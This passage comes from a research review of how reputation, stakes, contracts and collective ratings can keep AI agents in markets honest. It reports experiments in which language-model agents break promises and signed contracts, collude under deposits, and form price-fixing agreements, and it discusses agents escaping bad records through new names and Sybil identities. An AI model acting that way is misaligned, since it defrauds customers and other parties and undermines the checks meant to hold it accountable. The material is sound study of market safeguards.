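The patient agent is always honest, but the impatient one steals once its business passes about $45,000 a month. Each extra dollar of monthly business adds 70 cents to what an agent can steal and 6 cents a month to its honest income. That extra income is worth $1.20 today to the patient agent, whose discount factor is 0.95, but only 60 cents to the impatient one, whose discount factor is 0.90. A better reputation therefore raises both what an agent can gain by stealing and what it would lose, and for the impatient agent the gain grows faster.

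*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a common proposal, in which markets cap the transactions of low-trust agents and let highly rated ones work with minimal intervention. If agents are impatient, such a market removes its checks where theft is most profitable. It would be safer to cap every agent's transactions below what it would lose by starting again with no reputation.

A thief that keeps its name may also lose little business. If each period's feedback makes up a tenth of the reputation level, one theft lowers a perfect level only to 0.9 and cuts business by about 5%. In the paper's simulations, theft was generally profitable in fewer situations when the thief had to restart from nothing. However, an agent that can choose will keep its name where customers forgive and take a new one where they don't, so a market has to impose a large loss on the thief either way.

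### What a stake adds

When reputation alone is too weak to keep an agent honest, a stake can make up the difference. Suppose capital costs 3% a month. The paper's formulas then imply that the impatient agent with $100,000 of business stays honest if it must stake about $8,000. An agent that ignored the future would need to stake about $61,000, so reputation still provides most of the deterrent.

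A stake can also reduce the quality of the agent's work. Locking up $30,000 would cost this agent $900 a month, cutting its monthly profit from $6,000 to $5,100. Any extra business that good work might bring would then be 15% less profitable, so the agent would have less reason to do good work. *Tempting the Agent* proves that effort never rises with the stake, assuming that the agent stays honest and that the cost of capital is proportional to the stake. The paper recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft and suggests that paying interest on stakes would reduce the problem.

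An agent's effort also falls as its level rises, because it has less left to gain. Effort increases with maturity, because a long record makes good ratings more valuable. If most harm comes from carelessness, as in the team experiments, a large stake against theft could therefore make things worse. A stake that the agent also lost for careless work might avoid this, but the model doesn't include one.

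### Cheap names and the newcomers who pay for them

When new names are free, customers have reason to distrust every new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate the loss from this distrust. In their model, members of a large population are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new one.

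Cooperation survives if newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes defect against them. If new players replace a tenth of the population each round, established players have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A player who defects and returns under a new name then loses as much as the defection gained. Established players therefore have no reason to defect against one another, but the population loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring.

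Friedman and Resnick prove that if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment at first. Players could spare newcomers this by agreeing to stop cooperating for good after any defection, but then a single mistake, such as a mistyped key, would end all cooperation.

They consider two ways around the dues. One is an entry fee, which wastes nothing in itself because the money only changes hands. But players differ in wealth. With the same turnover, a fee that deters someone who values money at a hundredth of the usual rate would cost an ordinary player the equivalent of 111 points. Ordinary players expect to earn only about 10 points before they leave, so they would stay out.

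The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each applicant is and certifies one permanent pseudonym per person for each marketplace. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Players can still use ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion. This would give agents a lasting record without making their owners' identities public. Such exposure is one of the drawbacks that worry Chan and colleagues. The identifier would have to belong to the operator, though, since an operator can create any number of agents. An operator that can cheaply register new companies could still get several identifiers.

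For now, designers of agent markets mostly plan to put newcomers at an initial disadvantage. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests higher stakes, restricted tasks or demonstration tasks for new agents, and leaves the right balance to future experiments. In Friedman and Resnick's model, starting newcomers on low-stakes work is less efficient than requiring dues from them that benefit established players.

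### Many names at once

An operator can use Sybil identities to prepare a second agent before the first is caught. While the first is still earning, the operator's other agents can hire the second and praise it to build its reputation. In the first example, a theft would then cost the operator only what it spent on the second agent, which could be much less than 530.

A marketplace can make fake ratings more expensive by counting only ratings from paid jobs. If it charges a 5% commission, an operator that pays itself $10,000 for fake jobs loses $500. That protects customers who entrust the agent with small sums, but not those who entrust it with $10,000.

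Chishti and colleagues propose choosing the agents that check each job at random, so that an agent can't pick checkers that will favor it. Random choice helps less if one party secretly owns many of the checkers. A party that owns 30% of them has about a 22% chance of controlling at least two of the three on any job. Chishti and colleagues also keep a separate record for each kind of work, so that an agent can't use a reputation built on 500 easy debugging jobs to win a security audit that protects $10 million. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) pool the ratings that many agents give to the services and tools they use, and test their system against simulated lying and collusion. Pooling helps because each agent sees little of the market, but the ratings aren't independent if the same party controls many of the agents that give them.

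### How a group passes on a bad name

A shared reputation is useful when outsiders can see what a group did but only partly see what each member did. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993; journal version 1996) starts from this condition. Outsiders could ignore the group if they saw every member's conduct perfectly. If neither outsiders nor the group saw any member's conduct, no member would have a reason to protect the shared reputation.

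In an example of Tirole's model, 40% of a group's members are always honest, 10% always cheat, and 50% are opportunists who cheat when it pays. A tenth of the members leave each period, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them. If a member has cheated before, a customer dealing with them has a 50% chance of discovering it. Customers hand over important work only if they are at least 80% sure the member will be honest, and otherwise offer routine work.

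Either honesty or cheating can become entrenched. If the opportunists are honest, a member with no known offences has a 94% chance of being honest. Customers therefore trust such members, which gives the opportunists a reason to stay honest. If the opportunists cheat, the chance falls to 55%, and customers give every member only routine work. A clean record then brings no benefit, so the opportunists have no reason to stop cheating.

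Suppose also that an agent gains 3.5 points by cheating, that important work is worth 10 points a period more than routine work, and that the discount factor is 0.95. In the honest group, an opportunist that started cheating would gain 3.5 points a period and lose about 4.3 on average, so it doesn't cheat.

Then an unusual temptation leads every opportunist to cheat in the same period. Because they now have cheating on their records, they keep cheating. Even if all the newcomers were honest, customers would offer only routine work for the next seven periods, because too many old cheats with no known offences would remain. For a newcomer, cheating through those seven periods is worth about 16 points. The important work it might lose afterwards is worth at most 11.5, so it cheats too. Every later generation faces the same choice, and the group never recovers. A crackdown that stops all cheating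 for one period doesn't help, because six periods of distrust remain, and cheating through them is still worth more than the important work a newcomer might lose.

This trap depends on customers not knowing how long each member has been in the group. A registry of AI agents could publish the date each one joined, and customers could then trust those that joined after the scandal. But an agent that had cheated could take a new name and look like a recent arrival, so this works only if names are hard to replace. Customers that are language models may also judge newcomers differently. In the simulations of *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a newcomer to a group of capable agents started with no record rather than with hostility.

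In a second version of the model, the group polices itself. Car buyers don't know who built a particular car, so they pay according to the firm's reputation, and the firm dismisses workers it catches doing poor work. Workers at a firm with a good reputation are paid well and have more to lose, while those at a firm with a bad reputation are paid little and have less reason to improve. Once most of its opportunists have fallen into bad habits, the firm may recover only by dismissing everyone, including the honest workers. An operator could replace a whole team of AI agents far more cheaply than a firm could replace its staff, but customers would need evidence that the new agents were different.

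### Watching, hiding and leaving

When operators share a rating, they also share the punishment for one member's misconduct. Suppose ten operators who each earn 100 a month sell under one name, and one of them can steal 1,500. If the scandal would cost the group 2,000 in future income, the thief's share is only 200, so it steals. If customers would abandon the group, the thief would lose 2,000 in future income and be better off honest, but a theft would also cost the nine innocent operators 18,000 between them.

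Those nine therefore have a reason to watch the tenth. Economists have studied this incentive most closely in group lending, where borrowers without collateral are liable for one another's debts. *The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) shows that the incentive first affects whom borrowers choose as partners. Suppose safe borrowers repay 90% of the time and risky ones 60%, and a borrower who succeeds must pay 100 if its partner fails. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a safe borrower 27 on average and a risky borrower 18. Risky borrowers can't offer enough to attract safe partners, so safe borrowers pair with each other. A market for AI agents could use the same test, since an operator that refuses to share liability with another may have reason to think the other's agents are risky.

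In Ghatak and Guinnane's model, once a group has formed, joint liability makes borrowers work harder only if they can agree on how hard to work and enforce the agreement. Suppose a project pays 6 if it succeeds, a success probability of *p* costs 3.5*p*² in effort, and the lender has to recover 1.1 on average. A borrower responsible only for its own loan chooses a 59% chance of success. If it must also pay 1 whenever it succeeds and its partner fails, it still chooses 59%, because neither borrower counts what its own effort saves the other. With an enforceable agreement on effort, the chance rises to 76%. Joint liability therefore needs easy monitoring or strong sanctions among the members. AI agents could easily read one another's logs, but they have no neighbours to shame them, so the group would need its own fines or the power to expel members.

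Operators also have an incentive to free-ride on monitoring. In the group of ten, a check that lowers the chance of a theft by one percentage point is worth 20 to each innocent operator and 180 to the nine combined. If it costs 50, no operator will pay for it alone. The group has to share the cost, perhaps by jointly paying for a safety lead like the one that worked in the team experiments.

As with shared deposits, an operator that discovers a theft may prefer to hide it. Reporting the theft costs the operator 2,000 if the report destroys the shared name, while silence costs 1,000 on average if outsiders discover half of such thefts. Customers who want to hear about thefts must therefore keep the cost of a self-reported theft below 1,000 for each innocent member. The lower they set this cost, the less reason members have to prevent thefts.

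Joint liability can make a borrower default when it would otherwise have repaid, as Ghatak and Guinnane explain using a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate. Suppose a borrower owes 500, and future loans are worth 800 to it. It would repay its own debt, but if its partner defaults, it must pay 1,000 or lose access to loans anyway, so it defaults too. A shared rating has the same weakness, because once one agent has committed a breach that is sure to ruin the group's reputation, the others lose nothing more by cheating too. Strong social ties can prevent this, but de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016) find that joint liability works better than individual liability only when those ties are moderately strong. When ties are weak, liability for other people's debts does too much damage, and when they are very strong, borrowers help one another without a formal rule.

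The best members may also leave. Suppose four agents do work worth 100, 80, 60 and 40, and customers pay the group's average of 70 for each. If agents can prove their quality on their own, the best one leaves and the average falls to 60. The second-best then leaves, followed by the third. An agent that can't take its record with it has to accept a newcomer's worse terms elsewhere, which holds the group together but also traps honest agents with a dishonest partner.

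### Which group should carry the record

For AI agents, the group could be a team, an operator's whole fleet or all copies of a model. A team is a good choice when harm comes from how its members work together, as in the ledger example, but it is also the easiest group to replace. The three operators could dissolve theirs after the scandal and form a new one the same day with the same agents and an empty record. They could also replace one agent per job until no original member was left, or sell a well-regarded team to someone who planned to exploit its reputation.

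The record could instead follow the members into their next team. Customers then shouldn't average the members' records, because three agents with a breach could join seven new Sybil identities and lower the share of members with a breach to 30%. Judging a team by its worst member prevents this dilution, but it punishes the third operator in the ledger example as harshly as the first, and an agent that takes a new name still escapes its record.

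An operator is harder to replace than an agent, especially if its record is tied to a verified legal identity. A rating for the whole fleet also gives the operator a reason to take care with every agent. But in a large fleet, one serious breach among 10,000 routine jobs barely changes an average rating, so customers would have to look at serious breaches separately. An operator's rating also doesn't show which combinations of operators are dangerous.

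Copies of a model share their flaws, so one copy's failure is evidence about all of them. There is more reason to judge new copies by the record of older ones than to judge Tirole's newcomers by their predecessors, because the copies really are alike, at least until operators give them different instructions or training. But this shared record is a weak deterrent. If 1,000 operators use the same model and a theft costs them 2,000 in total, the thief's share is 2. The other operators can't inspect the thief's logs or expel it. The developer could fix the model, but it could also escape the record by releasing a new version under a new name.

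It therefore makes sense to use the operator's record to deter misconduct and the model's record to predict it. A team's record is mainly useful as a list of who worked with whom, which might reveal a coalition that keeps re-forming.

Very little formal work treats group reputation for AI agents. *Tempting the Agent* models a single agent, and the systems of Chishti and colleagues and of Chard and colleagues rate agents or tools one at a time. The theories of groups were written about officials, workers and borrowers. Tirole models groups whose members keep the same names, while Friedman and Resnick model players who can change names but don't belong to groups, so neither theory covers a group whose members can leave after a breach and rejoin under new names.

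## Experiments: agents that negotiate and sign contracts

The theory of contracts assumes that agents can find a good contract, agree to it and then act differently because of it. Researchers have tested these abilities in small games, first with agents that learn by trial and error and then with language models.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program starts by acting more or less at random and increasingly repeats whatever earned it the most reward. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, trained groups of two, four and eight agents this way. Their paper is an earlier version of the paper by Haupt and colleagues that contains the theorem for Markov games.

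In Cleanup, one of its five tasks, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to the others and the apples stop growing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, so agents that strip a patch bare lose future harvests. In Emergency Merge, slow cars hold up an ambulance that loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The other two tasks are a prisoner's dilemma and a game of shared investment.

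The researchers wrote the contract for each task and left the agents to choose one number, which in Cleanup was the payment for each piece of waste removed. One agent proposed a number, and any other agent could veto it.

The experiments compared agents that could sign contracts with three alternatives: agents trained separately, agents that could give one another rewards but not promise them, and a central controller that chose every agent's actions to maximize the total reward. The second alternative is the most useful comparison because it shows whether agents need binding promises or only the ability to give rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma and simpler versions of Cleanup, agents that could only give rewards settled into the same kind of poor outcome as agents trained separately, while agents with contracts reached or came close to the best total.

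Ordinary training often failed in the harder versions of Cleanup and Harvest. An agent might propose a good contract before anyone had learned to work under it, earn little and stop proposing it. The researchers' training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), trains agents in two stages. For most of the training, the agents play under randomly drawn contracts, so they learn what each contract is worth. MOCA then freezes how they play and trains them only on which contracts to propose and accept.

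With MOCA, the agents earned at least as much in total as the central controller in almost every version of the three complex tasks, and often much more. The controller can do worse because it also has to learn, and with eight agents that have five possible moves each, it must choose among 390,625 combinations. MOCA did worse than the controller in the investment game, where ordinary contract training worked well, probably because the best behavior was simple enough to learn early. In Harvest with two agents, agents trained separately did best. The field was so large that they rarely got in each other's way, so a contract had little to fix.

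### First trials with language models

A language model can read a contract and respond to it without training on the task. Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, put two language-model agents, Gizmo and Glitch, into the video game Minecraft. The agents negotiated a contract in plain English, and a judge then assessed whether they had kept to it. In one task, they shared a mine with 12 pieces of iron, worth 4 emeralds each to Gizmo, and 6 diamonds, worth 5 emeralds each to Glitch. Without a contract, each mined selfishly, and some of the ore went to the agent that valued it less.

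In one negotiation, Gizmo offered to take the iron, leave the diamonds and pay Glitch 10 emeralds, which would have given Gizmo 38 and Glitch 40. Glitch forgot to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total, thought the split was 48 to 40, and asked for 14. They settled on 11, which gave Gizmo 37 and Glitch 41. The contract allocated the ore correctly, but Glitch gained an emerald after an error that Gizmo never pointed out. Contracts also helped in a version of Cleanup. The best one gave each agent one permanent job, because switching between jobs wasted time. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

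Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 agents on three of the tasks that reinforcement learners had faced. Their paper, *Get It Cooperating*, came from a research project (FRP-38) of the blockchain organization Flashbots. Contracts tripled total rewards in the prisoner's dilemma and raised them by 40% in the investment game and 33% in Harvest, where the apples lasted an average of 18 rounds instead of 13. Each Harvest figure comes from only five runs.

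The agents earned less when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long. In one run of the investment game, an agent refused every contract and contributed nothing, and the others began to copy it.

Signing a contract also didn't guarantee that an agent would follow it. According to Flashbots' *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games*, GPT-4 agents in Harvest sometimes agreed to restrictions on picking nearby apples, picked them anyway and paid the penalty. The penalty was certain, but it didn't deter agents that hadn't understood what they had signed. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 rarely broke contracts this way because they turned down more of them.

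### Six models and four games

These trials mainly compared contracts with having no contract, while Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. Their benchmark covers six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they count as two. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The researchers gave the actions neutral labels in the prompts and told each model to maximize its own points.

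Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma described earlier. In the public-goods game, each of three players can keep 1 point or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players get an equal share. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5 points, but a player gets back only half of its own contribution. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, and the business owner separately decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the owner shares, each gets 10. If the investor invests and the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor doesn't invest and the owner doesn't share, each gets 4.

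The models wrote their own contracts in four steps:

1. Each player proposes a payment for every action. A positive number is what a player taking that action collects from the others, and a negative number is what it pays them.
2. The players vote on the proposals and can approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and chance breaks ties.
3. Each player decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.
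4. The players choose their actions, and software adds the payments to their scores.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a payment of 2 points for cooperating would work like the fine of 1.5 described earlier.

The models chose mediators by a similar vote. Under repetition, a player met the same partners again and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, it met new partners each round and saw their recent records. A second version of reputation also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. In both cases, the models were told there was an 80% chance of another round.

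The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Game | No mechanism | Reputation | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.36–0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
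| Trust | 0.09 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.23–0.32** | **0.59** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Contracts have the highest average largely because of the public-goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator, and with three players there are more chances for someone to spoil the arrangement. Both models signed contracts more reliably.

The trust scores don't show how often owners shared, because the two players' total is 20 whenever the investor pays in. A score of 0.89 therefore means that investors usually paid in, but owners could have cheated many of them.

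### Why the averages rise to almost 1

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that scored best. The simulation starts with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs gain share from the others. Average payoffs rise to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with mediators or contracts.

The simulation changes only how much weight each model's recorded results receive, and the models themselves don't learn. With any of these three mechanisms, the models that cooperate reliably with one another earn the most, so their weight grows, while that of unreliable partners such as GPT-4o shrinks. In the public-goods game with repetition, for example, the average payoff rises from 1.17 points to the maximum of 1.50. Without a mechanism, the simulation favors defection. GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time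 in most of the games, loses out to models that exploit it, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because partners changed every round and there were no fixed match-ups to score.

This result is encouraging for a market in which customers can tell which agents earn more and can switch to them. But the simulation leaves out price. Qwen was the cheapest model to run, so many users might keep it even if it cooperated badly.

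### Good proposals and bad bargains

The models were good at designing contracts for the simpler games. Of their proposals, 94% for the public-goods game and 81% for the prisoner's dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, 83% of Claude's proposals did this, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. The trust game may have been harder partly because the contract's payments have to make cooperating at least 10 points more attractive, compared with 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. The vote made up for some bad proposals, since a group often needed only one good proposal.

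Individual models could still do badly when the group did well. With contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public-goods game, less than the 1 point each player would get if nobody contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages varied greatly between the three runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's results and GPT-4's penalties in Harvest are a reason for operators to limit what an agent may sign on their behalf.

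Contracts were also no longer the best mechanism when the problem was coordination. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Neither has a reason to let the other down, so each only needs to be confident enough that the other will come. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and at least 4.89 with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen did hardly better with contracts than with no mechanism, perhaps because the extra steps confused them. Much of the harm in the team experiments described earlier came from poor coordination, so the stag hunt ranking may be more relevant to them than the ranking from the four dilemmas.

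### Why reputation did poorly

The models made little use of good records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. A few early defections can then spread, because models defected at least 80% of the time against partners that had just defected.

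A record of defection is also ambiguous, since the player may have defected to punish a cheat. The second version of reputation gave the models the information to tell whether a defection was a punishment, but they did worse with it, averaging 0.23 instead of 0.32. They may have struggled with the long histories.

The agents also didn't seem to weigh the future as the theory assumes. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, lowering the chance of another round from 90% to 70% raised the average payoff from 1.32 to 1.54 points. Payoffs should have fallen, because a good reputation is worth less when fewer rounds are likely to follow.

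These results may understate what reputation can do in a real market, where customers can go elsewhere. Players in the benchmark could not refuse a partner, so they could punish a cheat only by defecting, which damaged their own records. Each record covered an individual, so the experiment did not test group reputation.

### Promises that agents can break

The players in the benchmark all act at once, but in many real deals one side performs first and has to trust the other to follow. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built CT-Bench to study this problem in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*.

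Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move costs a chip of the color of the square the player enters. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and both also have two green chips for the goal and any trades. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. The prompt tells each player to be selfish and gives it the best routes for both sides.

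Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On 20 boards, either player can finish alone, and on another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's future moves but may later refuse. They broke an average of 32% of these promises. With a coded contract, the players first negotiate which squares each will pay for. A judge model turns their agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and software then moves the chips automatically. A player that no longer has the chips it owes scores zero. The table gives the two players' joint reward as a share of the maximum.

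| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint reward without a contract | Joint reward with a coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The average rose from 0.77 to 0.89, but almost all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Haiku and Maverick had little room to improve. Scout broke more than half its promises but gained nothing from a contract, so broken promises can't alone explain why some models gained and others didn't.

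Pairing different models shows more clearly that a contract helps a lot with an unreliable partner but can do slight harm with a fairly reliable one. On boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 and kept only 6 of its 102 promises. Without a contract, Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a coded contract, they averaged 65.2 and 48.5. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Haiku, the two averaged 69.5 and 60.5 without a contract and 60 each with one.

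Contracts also mattered less when there was no delay. In a version where players swapped chips immediately, coded contracts raised the average joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Paying for the result instead of the move

Wyse and colleagues also tested an outcome-conditional payment, in which one player promises the other up to 20 of its points if the promiser reaches the goal. Suppose Blue needs one more red chip to finish and has promised Red 10 points if it does. Red loses 5 points by handing over the chip but receives 10 when Blue finishes, for a net gain of 5. Software enforces the payment, but Red can still refuse to give up the chip.

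This contract barely helped. Players broke 30% of their promises instead of 32%, and the joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.78. It had more effect at bottlenecks, where one player controlled the last squares before the goal. The share of broken promises there fell from 30% to 21%.

The coded contract carried out a promise automatically. The payment only gave the player a reason to keep its promise, and the player still had to work out that giving away a chip now would earn it more points later. Payments worked well in the games Tewolde and colleagues used, where each player made one choice and could calculate its consequences from a short description. For longer tasks, these results support using contracts that carry out the promised action rather than ones that reward the final outcome, at least for models like these.

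### Why natural-language contracts did worse than none

In a third kind of contract, the judge model left the agreement in ordinary language. Before each move, it reread the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 46% of games with these contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with coded contracts.

The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, an average of 2.6 per game. But each player needed two chips from the other, or four between them, so most pairs still had to make further deals. Pairs with coded contracts proposed three further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while pairs with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When players with a natural-language contract refused a deal, they cited the contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for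 players with a coded one. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the players relied too heavily on an insufficient agreement.

The judge was probably not the main cause. Only three of the 1,155 moves it approved fell outside the agreement. This figure doesn't include moves it wrongly refused, but many such refusals would have reduced the number of squares the contracts covered in play.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the contract in code, however. Players with a coded contract saw a short list of terms and had to confirm it, which gave them a chance to notice what was missing, while players with a natural-language contract had only their conversation. A written summary in plain English, with the same confirmation step, might have worked nearly as well as code.

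Such a check would be useful, because the negotiations contained many mistakes. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue corrected the mistake but insisted that it could finish alone, which was impossible on that board. They needed several more messages to agree on a contract that covered the right squares.

### Who gained on unequal boards

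On the 40 boards where only Blue needed help, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68%. Red's score did not change significantly, although Red had the stronger bargaining position.

For example, suppose both players have a route of six squares and Blue needs one red chip. Red can finish alone with 10 of its 16 chips left, for a score of 70. If each player supplies the chip for one of the other's moves, both score 70. Blue would have scored nothing without the deal, but Red is no better off. Red could instead take a route with two blue squares and ask Blue to supply both chips. Red would then score 75 and Blue 65, so both would gain compared with no deal.

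To find this deal, Red has to plan a new route and a contract at the same time. The models tended to settle for an even exchange, and on 49% of these boards each player paid for the same number of squares. With a coded contract, both players scored more than they could have alone on only 6% of the boards, and without one this never happened.

Contracts over points had more lopsided terms, and on 39% of the unequal boards only one player was due to receive anything. Information also helped the stronger side. When copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips and routes, Red negotiated a net payment of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they could not. An operator in a weak position may therefore want its agent to reveal less, even though openness makes a good contract easier to find.

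### What the games leave out

Software enforced these contracts almost perfectly. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their agents cannot break a contract, because the contract directly changes their rewards. The language models also had no way to hide an action from the software or leave without paying. As with bonds, these contracts could fail if an adjudicator missed some breaches.

The games were also small enough for a contract to cover every relevant action, and the players knew what each outcome was worth. In the ledger example, the third agent didn't know that its table contained stolen figures, so it had no reason to propose a term about them. GPT-4 did worse when it had a wider choice of contracts, so success in small games may not carry over to work where the agents have to decide what the contract should cover.

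The prompts probably make contracts look more useful than they would be for many working teams. Tewolde et al. and Wyse et al. both told the models to pursue their own scores, which made cooperation rare or fragile without a mechanism. Agents with a shared goal might cooperate without a contract and fail for other reasons.

More importantly for safety, the main scores count only what the players earn. Contracts raised the score in the traveller's dilemma from 0.06 to 0.71, but the models achieved this by writing and keeping the kind of price-fixing agreement described earlier.

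Yan and colleagues came closest to including outsiders. In one version of Harvest, only two of the four agents could sign contracts, and they earned 28.6% more than the other two. Going by the published totals, the agents without contracts earned about 2.5 points each, roughly the same as in games where nobody had a contract. The contracts therefore don't seem to have lowered the outsiders' earnings, though five runs are too few to be sure. The outsiders did pick apples more aggressively in response, even when they knew how the contracts worked.

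None of these experiments tested whether some signers would collude against the rest. CT-Bench has only two players, so a coalition would have nobody to exclude. The public-goods game has three players, and the reinforcement learners played in groups of up to eight, but everyone in a group faced the same contract and no members could make a separate deal in secret. Testing for collusion would be especially valuable because agents that can negotiate a useful contract may also be able to negotiate a collusion deposit.

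## Experiments: agents under deposits, ratings and penalties

The theory of bonds assumes that an agent compares what it would gain from a breach with what it would lose on average. A learning program can incur the penalty many times and stop doing whatever caused it, while a language model usually just reads about the penalty in its instructions. In experiments, learning programs behave roughly as the theory predicts. Language models are often more honest than it predicts, and the size of the stake explains only part of their behavior.

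### Learning programs with a stake

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, simulated 100 providers of computing power that run jobs for an AI market. In each of 500 rounds, a provider could do a job honestly or cheat by skipping part of it. Each provider kept a running estimate of what each choice had earned it and usually picked the one with the higher estimate. Audits always detected cheating, and a provider caught cheating lost both its fee and its stake.

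| Checks | Honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Stake, with audits of 10% of jobs | 89.1% |
| Stake, with audits of 10% of jobs, plus reputation | 95.7% |
| Stake, with audits of every job | 98.8% |

The first and last figures are about as extreme as the simulation allows, because near the end each provider still chose at random about 2.4% of the time, and roughly half of those choices would have been the less profitable one. So practically every provider had learned to cheat when there were no audits and not to cheat under full audits.

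When 10% of jobs were audited, some of the providers that still cheated may have been lucky. A provider that cheats on ten jobs in a row has a 35% chance of avoiding an audit, and these learners gave most weight to recent results. The theory assumes that agents know the odds, but these agents learned only from their own results. Adding reputation, which raised the later pay of providers that passed their audits, helped about as much as raising the audit rate from 10% to 14%.

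Shi and colleagues don't give the stake for this simulation, but their formula is the earlier condition for a single agent, with the fee counted as part of the bond. Suppose a job pays $100 and cheating saves $48, about the average in their model. At a 10% audit rate, the fee and the stake together must exceed $480, so the stake must exceed $380. They recommend a stake of $700, because costs vary from job to job. When audits covered fewer than 5% of jobs, honesty was the better choice in fewer than 99% of cases, even with a $1,500 stake.

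These providers had only two options. They couldn't bribe an auditor, work together or come back under a new name, and no audit punished an honest provider, so the result supports the simplest version of the theory but doesn't test the complications that make bonds expensive.

### Models that read about a deposit

Liu and colleagues tested their reporting game on language models. Ten simulated robots chose jobs from a shared pool, and each job paid 100. Between two and five of them could collude, either by deferring to one another to keep the rest away from the jobs or by having one robot block the others' path. Each robot posted an honesty deposit, normally 1,000, and could earn its partners' deposits by reporting them.

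In the main comparison, the researchers decided in advance whether a robot would report, so the results show what a report can achieve but not whether a model would make one. The robots finished 70.5% of the jobs when nobody colluded, 62.3% when two of them colluded by blocking, and 70.5% again when the blocking was followed by a report. Colluding by deferring raised the completion rate slightly, to as much as 73.5%, so a manager who looked only at output would have seen nothing wrong.

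In another test, the models chose whether to collude under deposits of different sizes. With no deposit, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 colluded every time. With the randomness of the models' answers turned off, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the highest randomness setting, collusion came close to zero in all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

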